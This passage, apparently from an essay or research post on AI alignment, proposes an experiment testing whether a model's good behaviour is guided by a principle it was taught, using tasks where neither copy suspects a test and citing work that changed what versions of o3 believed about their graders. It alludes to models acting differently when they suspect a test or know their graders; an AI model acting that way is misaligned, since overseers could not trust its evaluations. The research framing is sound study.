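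A fairer comparison would give two copies of one model the same amount of training on the same good behaviour, but teach only one of them the written principle behind it. Researchers would then test both on long tasks in which following the principle makes success harder and neither copy suspects a test. They could also change only the principle, for example by training both copies on documents announcing that the developer has revised it, much as Højmark and colleagues changed what versions of o3 believed about their graders. If the principle guides the copy that learned it, that copy's behaviour should follow the revision, as Ruth goes to the police station once she hears about the council's new rule. If that copy states the new principle correctly but behaves as before, it has learned to recite the principle and to behave well as two separate skills.
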